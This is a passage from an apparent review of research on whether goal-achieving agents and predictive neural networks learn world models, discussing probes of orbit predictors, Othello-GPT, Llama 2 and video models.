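Suppose two levers open a door with the same probability. Pulling either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal the probability. The proof extends this to every action. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so an observer who sees only the choices can never rule out that the actions all have the same effects.

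This result does not count against short-range forecasting. A forecaster who gives the door a 30% chance of opening has stated the transition probability. In these environments, the one-step probabilities for every state and action determine the probabilities of everything that happens later, as they did for the Markov chain in an earlier section. The short-sighted agent reveals less because it only has to rank its options. A test of immediate choices is therefore much weaker than a test of immediate forecasts, and an agent could pass the first and fail the second.

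A forecaster may have seen only some of the possible actions. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Someone who watches a person pull only the left lever can learn to forecast that person's results perfectly, but will have no evidence about the right lever.

### Randomness, hidden states and memory

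Real agents often randomise and rarely observe everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the goal theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below that limit the method still works, but the errors can be larger. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.011 to 0.013 at depth 5,001.

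Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the agent will prefer "the door opens once" to "it stays shut four times in a row", which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. But it will prefer "it stays shut three times in a row" to "the door opens once", because three failures in a row have a probability of about 0.34. From these two choices, the observer can already tell that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

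The result for partly hidden environments is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and the agent has unlimited time, so after its first action it can wander at random and will eventually reach the room and pull the lever often enough. It may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. It uses its knowledge only for the first choice, which requires the right probability. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and suspects that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world at all.

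In all these results the agent receives a description of its goal or its environment and responds to it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must work out for itself which of several environments it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan had already extended the theorem about shifts to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, but still with a known shift. Their first theorem is that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that place with a different memory in each, or at least with different probabilities of holding each possible memory. Their second theorem is that if the memory is good enough to estimate the value of certain one-step test goals, an observer can decode approximate transition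 probabilities from it.

They tested this in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In one version the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which arm it should reach but not which version it is in. The researchers trained several kinds of neural network, with eight runs of each:

| Agent | Success rate |
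|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent memory, two variants | 75% and 78% |
| No memory, but given the version | 100% |

An agent that picked an arm at random would have succeeded half the time. The network without memory did worse because its training at the fork pushed it toward both arms, and it often failed to choose one before time ran out.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the version from each network's internal state. On the first arrival at the fork, they did no better than guessing for any network, because nothing in the corridor differs between the versions and an agent can learn the version only by trying an arm. After an agent had tried one and returned, they could read the version correctly from the networks with memory 97% to 100% of the time.

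Support for the second theorem was more mixed. At the fork, a decoder that used the memory of one recurrent network got the next position wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the network with a three-step memory, the error fell only from 47% to 33%, although this network was the most successful of those that had to infer the version. An observer can't necessarily decode more from an agent that performs better.

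### What an ordinary test score leaves open

The theorems assume agents that do well across a very large range of shifts or goals. Researchers usually have weaker evidence, a held-out score that measures predictions on new data from the same source as the training data. In the example of X and Y, a model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X would get identical scores on any number of undisturbed pairs, but their forecasts would differ by 0.4 if X were set to 1 even once.

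Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and found it in practice as well as in theory. Image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training got almost the same scores on held-out images, but their accuracy varied more on corrupted images.

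D'Amour and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a model of an epidemic. In a version of their example, one model assumes that each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and that 10% of the infected recover each day. In another, the figures are 0.6 and 40%. Both predict that infections will at first grow by about 20% a day, so the models can't be told apart from early case counts. If nobody intervenes, the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 58%. If people halve their contacts early on, the first keeps growing by about 5% a day and the second starts to shrink. A government deciding whether to restrict contacts therefore needs to know which model is right, even though either could forecast next week's case numbers.

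Later work has not removed the difficulty. In the 2025 experiments by Richens and colleagues, every set of agents failed completely at some goals, whatever the depth, even though some had a low average failure rate. Strictly speaking, then, their theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance may often be enough, but the evidence comes from one small kind of environment. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) starts from the premise that models that predict well often mix several causes in their internal variables, which makes them less reliable when conditions change. It proposes adding an explicit causal structure. The taxi-route networks that could not cope with detours fit this explanation.

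A tester could try more shifts, and each success would rule out some rival models. For example, if setting X to 1 leaves the frequency of Y unchanged, X does not cause Y. But Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes an agent that copes with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, and no tester can try them all. They expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, which seems reasonable. If they are right, success under some shifts supports only the parts of the model that those shifts tested.

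### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent could meet all the theorems' requirements without consulting a model. In the lever example, an agent could look up its first action in a table that lists the best one for each k from 0 to 10. We can infer from where the entries change that the door opens about 30% of the time, but the agent makes no forecasts and does no planning. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows.

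A table is a less plausible explanation for an agent with very general abilities. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering all of them would soon be impossibly large. An agent of realistic size would have to work out its choices from something more compact. A transition model is an obvious candidate, but the theorems don't show that it's the only one.

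An observer who looks only at an agent's choices can also underestimate what it has learned, because an agent that has learned accurate transition probabilities may still act badly if it plans poorly. Richens and colleagues suggest that examining the agent's internal workings could succeed where their own method fails. Researchers who do this often alter an internal representation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can become circular, because the theorem of Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model.

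## What neural networks that predict well have learned

Neural networks offer a more direct test of what a good predictor has learned. Researchers can choose the law behind the training data, train a network only to predict, and then retrain it on new questions or examine its internal activity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to much besides planets. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well, as Kepler did, had also found Newton's law.

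### An accurate predictor of orbits

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record. The transformer had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, leaving less than 0.01% of the variation in positions unexplained. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

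To find out whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others when the data allow several. Someone who understands mechanics will use it to answer a new question about an orbit after seeing only a few examples, and the probe checks whether a network does the same:

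1. *Define the state.* In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, their relative velocity and their masses.
2. *Invent a quantity that depends only on the state.* For orbits, this is a randomly weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state.
3. *Fine-tune the network.* Train a copy of it briefly on 100 examples of the invented quantity, and let it predict the quantity for other orbits.
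4. *Repeat* with 100 different sets of examples, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. *Compare pairs of orbits.* If two orbits are in nearly the same state, each copy should give them nearly the same answer. If their states are very different, the answers should often differ too. The standard of comparison is a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same examples.

The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

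Vafa and colleagues then asked for the force itself. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of the sun's eight planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five random samples of solar systems, the program found these formulas behind the network's predictions:

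| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses and distances to a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on this method's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so symbolic regression can find the law when the predictions follow it.

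The control had an advantage, though, because it received the masses directly. A planet's path hardly reveals its mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, so no network could work out the force from the path alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and their paths reveal both masses. This network did no better on the probe. Its formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although it did at least shrink with distance.

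Three language models from 2025 also did badly on a smaller test. Each received 450 positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the missing values. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests how well language models find laws when they search for them deliberately, using simulated worlds with altered physics. In one example, a model correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance rather than its square, but it missed a constant northward push on everything. The displacement caused by such a push grows with the square of the elapsed time, so a law that omits it can predict well over short periods but badly over long ones.

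### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the first experiment. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than two random words. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each coordinate from the trained network as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent its symbol. The best fit had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate forces.

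This can't be the whole explanation, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly and must have had precise information about them in some form. But the criticism led to a better experiment, in which Liu and colleagues gave new networks the plain coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The team fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the best symbol-based ones for every amount of training data tested.

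What the networks had learned depended on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues looked for physical quantities with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. The R² values were roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Network that uses 100 past positions | Network that uses 2 past positions |
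|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The first network works more like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to many points, and the second works more like Newton. In this experiment, the first predicts better, especially over long stretches, because the fitted ellipse is less sensitive to an error in any one point.

It is easy to see why two positions favour forces. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

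next position = 2 · current position − previous position + Δt² · acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the star, and a network can calculate it from the current position alone.

The evidence for forces is a little weaker than it looks, because the same equation can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could therefore find the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in any network whose activity contains the last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next. The strength of the force is a better test because it is not a weighted sum of positions, and Liu and colleagues also report a close match for it. But all their planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

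The Keplerian network is not wrong either, because Kepler's ellipses follow exactly from Newton's laws for a single planet and its star. Both descriptions therefore give the same probabilities for every orbit in the data, which makes them the same data-generating law in the formal sense. Both networks would also have a world model under Zhu's broad definition, which covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

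The difference would matter if a collision changed the planet's velocity. After two new positions, the network with the short memory would have all the information it needs. The other network's 100 positions would still include 98 from the old orbit, so an ellipse fitted to all of them would be wrong. But if the star's mass doubled, the short-memory network would fail too, because it learned only the pull of the original star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which has found the mechanism will cope with radically new conditions.

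In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested orbit transformers under changed conditions. They compared ordinary training with a version that measured each planet's position relative to its star and also taught the network how its internal representation of a planet should change from one moment to the next. They fine-tuned both networks on 25 force values per orbit, then scored how closely the directions of the predicted and true forces matched. A score of 1 means the directions always match, and unrelated directions average 0.

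| Test orbits | Ordinary training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| More elongated | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Star twice as heavy | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The modified training gave the network no information about forces, so part of the original failure probably came from how the network learned rather than from prediction itself. But the improvement is modest, since a score of 0.54 still corresponds to a typical error of nearly 60 degrees. The comparison also uses only one training run of each kind.

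Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always follow Newton's laws more closely. Under these laws, a planet's angular momentum stays constant. When the researchers added a component for the geometry between the two bodies to the networks with relative coordinates, the average squared error in position fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

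### States that allow the same next moves

If networks like these don't generalise using Newton's state, they may be using something coarser. Vafa and colleagues looked for it in two simpler worlds, where they could list every legal move.

In the first world, a counter starts at the left end of a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, choosing at random among the moves that are possible. It can't move past either end. These are the chances of some short sequences of moves:

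| Position | Left | Right | Left twice | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

A forecast of one move can't distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4, because all three allow the same moves with the same chances. A forecast of two moves distinguishes all five positions. Longer lines need longer forecasts, because an end affects a forecast of k moves only if the counter could run into it within k moves. On a line of 101 positions, a forecast of 49 moves can't distinguish the three middle positions, but one of 50 can. As with the Markov chains in an earlier section, how far ahead a forecast must look depends on the process.

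A network that predicts only one move at a time must still keep track of the counter's position to be right every time. If it confused positions 2 and 3 and the counter then moved left, it couldn't reliably predict whether the counter could move left again. For every network that Vafa and colleagues trained on this line, the top prediction was always a legal move.

The probe nevertheless gave mixed results. For this world, the researchers labelled each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples. They then checked whether a network gave the same answer for different histories that end at the same position, and whether it told different positions apart. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network scores 0. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on these checks, respectively. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads the moves one by one and keeps a running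 summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

This difference may come from how the two types of network can do the task. The counter's position is always 1 plus the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. A transformer can recount the moves from the entire history whenever it needs to, but an LSTM has to keep the position in its summary. If this explanation is right, the LSTM has the position ready for new tasks, though both networks predict legal moves perfectly.

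The second world is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The networks were trained only on lists of moves. After training, more than 99% of their top predictions were legal moves, but every type of network was worse at distinguishing different states than it had been on the line. Training the transformer to predict Othello moves left its first score at about 0.70 and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62.

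Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped together states that allow the same next moves. They therefore split the second score in two:

| Transformer's score for telling states apart | Five-position line | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| States that allow the same moves | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| States that allow different moves | 0.71 | 0.63 |

All five types of network the researchers tested showed the same pattern. They also fine-tuned a network to draw the board. It often got discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one.

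The gap on the five-position line may have another cause. The three pairs of positions that allow the same moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while the other seven pairs average 2.3. A learner that knew every position exactly could still show such a gap if it gave similar answers for nearby positions. Othello boards that allow the same moves may also resemble each other in other ways.

The boards that the network drew are harder to explain this way. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found further evidence that legal moves matter. They trained their own Othello transformer and read its internal activity with linear probes. Squares that affected the next legal moves were easier to read than the others, but the probes read the others better than chance, so the network had learned about them too.

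They traced this to the training process. Correcting an error in the next-move prediction directly improves only the network's representation of squares that matter for that move. Representations of the other squares can improve in two indirect ways. A transformer's later predictions draw on what it calculated at earlier moves, so correcting a later error can improve an earlier representation. The network also uses the same parameters at every move, so what it learns when a square matters carries over to times when it doesn't. When the researchers blocked both routes in small networks trained on artificial tasks, the networks were much less reliable at representing information they didn't immediately need.

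The transfer experiments by Vafa and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board, which depends on every square. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The transformer trained on moves must have learned far more about the board than which moves were legal.

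### Reading the board from inside

The belief that predictors build internal models is much older than these networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats, after learning a maze, could take shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have anything similar.

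Othello became a standard test case in 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on legal games. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network predicted legal moves in unfamiliar branches of the game, so it had not simply memorised games. Using probes, the researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), when researchers altered that activity along the directions their probes had found, the network's predictions changed to match. This is stronger evidence than reading the board state alone, because it shows that the network uses the information to predict moves.

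A probe's high accuracy at reading the board can also be misleading, because remembering only where each player placed a disc, and ignoring all the flips, already gets many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures the accuracy of this simple method and compares the probes with it. A linear probe that classifies discs in Othello-GPT as black or white is about 74% accurate, which is worse than the simple method. One that classifies them as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player to move, is 98.6% accurate and closes 92% of the gap between the simple method and perfect accuracy.

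So the network does keep track of the flips, but it represents the discs relative to whoever is about to play. This simplifies predicting both players' moves, because the rules are then the same on every turn. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network did not properly represent the board. A probe can find a quantity only if someone thinks to look for it, a limitation that Liu and colleagues also acknowledge in their work on orbits.

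A more flexible, nonlinear probe can find information stored in more complicated ways. But it may also compute some of that information itself. The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a network that had stored only the moves.

The fine-tuning results of Vafa and colleagues are compatible with the accurate linear probe. The probe shows that the network's activity contains the board in an easily readable form, while fine-tuning tests whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new. If the activity contains both the board and the order of the moves, the network can fit 100 random labels by using the order, and will then give different answers for identical boards. Failing the fine-tuning test is therefore weak evidence that the network has no model of the board, but better evidence that people can't count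 on it to apply such a model to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues mainly care about.

### Maps of space and time

Language models raise a similar question on a larger scale. In a 2024 paper, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the 2023 model Llama 2 the names of places and historical figures. Linear probes of the model's internal activity predicted the places' latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, and the figures' years of death with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark described such information as the basic ingredients of a world model.

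Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each word has one fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near it. Predictions from the average of the vectors for the words in a name had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. With vectors for particular Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people and places that share a name, R² rose to about 0.8 for both.

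A high R² is also less impressive here than it seems, because someone who knew only each place's country could get at least 0.96 by always guessing that country's average location. Someone with a map should be able to order places within a country too. When Barenholtz compared places within the same country, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for one set of ordinary word vectors.

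Barenholtz then hid one continent at a time while training the probes. For the hidden continents, the predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average location. This is evidence against a single coherent map that a simple probe could read everywhere. But the failure may be partly due to the probes, which had no examples of how the network represents that part of the world.

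Llama 2 still located places much better than the article vectors did, with a median error of about 760 kilometres compared with 2,450. Barenholtz also doesn't claim that language models have no internal model of the world. Word vectors can't account for experiments that change a model's behaviour by intervening on its representations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a curve in Llama 2's activity that represents the release dates of songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020, and uses this representation to steer the model's behaviour. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) made similar interventions on representations of where objects are in a scene. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found information about time and place in the vectors that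 current models produce for pieces of text, but it used no interventions, so Barenholtz's objection applies to it too.

### Video models and a swinging lamp

Models that generate video are easier to test for a physical law because their output shows what they predict. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models 40 tasks with measurable answers. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Failures other than physics errors also lowered scores, because a video got no credit for its physics if objects vanished or changed too much.

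Some researchers have suggested that video-generating models have learned more physics than their videos show, since probes can read physical properties more accurately from a model's internal activity than from its output. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) tested this in models that generate body movements from text. These models repeatedly refine a rough estimate of the movement, and Ghorbani could calculate the physics of every estimate exactly. With all the probes tuned equally well, the internal activity added almost nothing to what the estimate showed about balance and flight. Early on, one model's activity did contain slightly more information than its estimate. Mostly, though, the same information was in the estimate but was easier to extract from the internal activity.

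Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, asked whether video models can learn a law from suitable examples. They further trained six existing models on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective was only to match the videos and included no law of motion.

The lamp is a pendulum, so its wide swings take slightly longer than its narrow ones. A swing of 60 degrees to either side takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. The effect was barely visible in the training videos, where it made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Even so, when shown two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models continued it with roughly the right change in timing. Most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a swing whose timing did not depend on its width, so the models hadn't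 simply copied the rhythm they were shown.

Some models failed when they were given only a still picture. Shown the lamp at 60 degrees and about to fall, the model Hunyuan left it hanging in the air, although it had predicted the swing correctly after two seconds of video. A still picture shows where the lamp is but not how fast it is moving, so the model had to infer that the lamp was starting from rest. A tester who used only still pictures would have concluded that Hunyuan had not learned the law, when it actually lacked the right starting state. This is good evidence for the general objection that a model that fails a test may still have learned the law.

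The researchers also changed the shaking halfway through some videos, in ways that never occurred in training. The lamp generated by the best model, Wan, responded accurately to 60 of the 63 changes. Sudden events were harder to predict. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks and hits the floor, it predicted at most about a third of the true loss of speed at each impact. Giving the model the true preceding frames made the block's position more accurate but did not correct the impacts, so the average error was a poor guide to whether the model got the impacts right.

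Two networks learned from the lamp videos without starting from an existing video model. On ordinary test cases, their errors were about half as large as Wan's, and after two seconds of video they also timed wide swings correctly. They did worse with lamps shorter or longer than any in training. Wan's swings matched a length beyond the training range, in the correct direction, in all 36 tests, while theirs did so in only 14 to 18. When a scene contained three hanging objects, the two networks merged the objects into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six existing models kept the objects separate, probably because they had first learned from many kinds of other videos.
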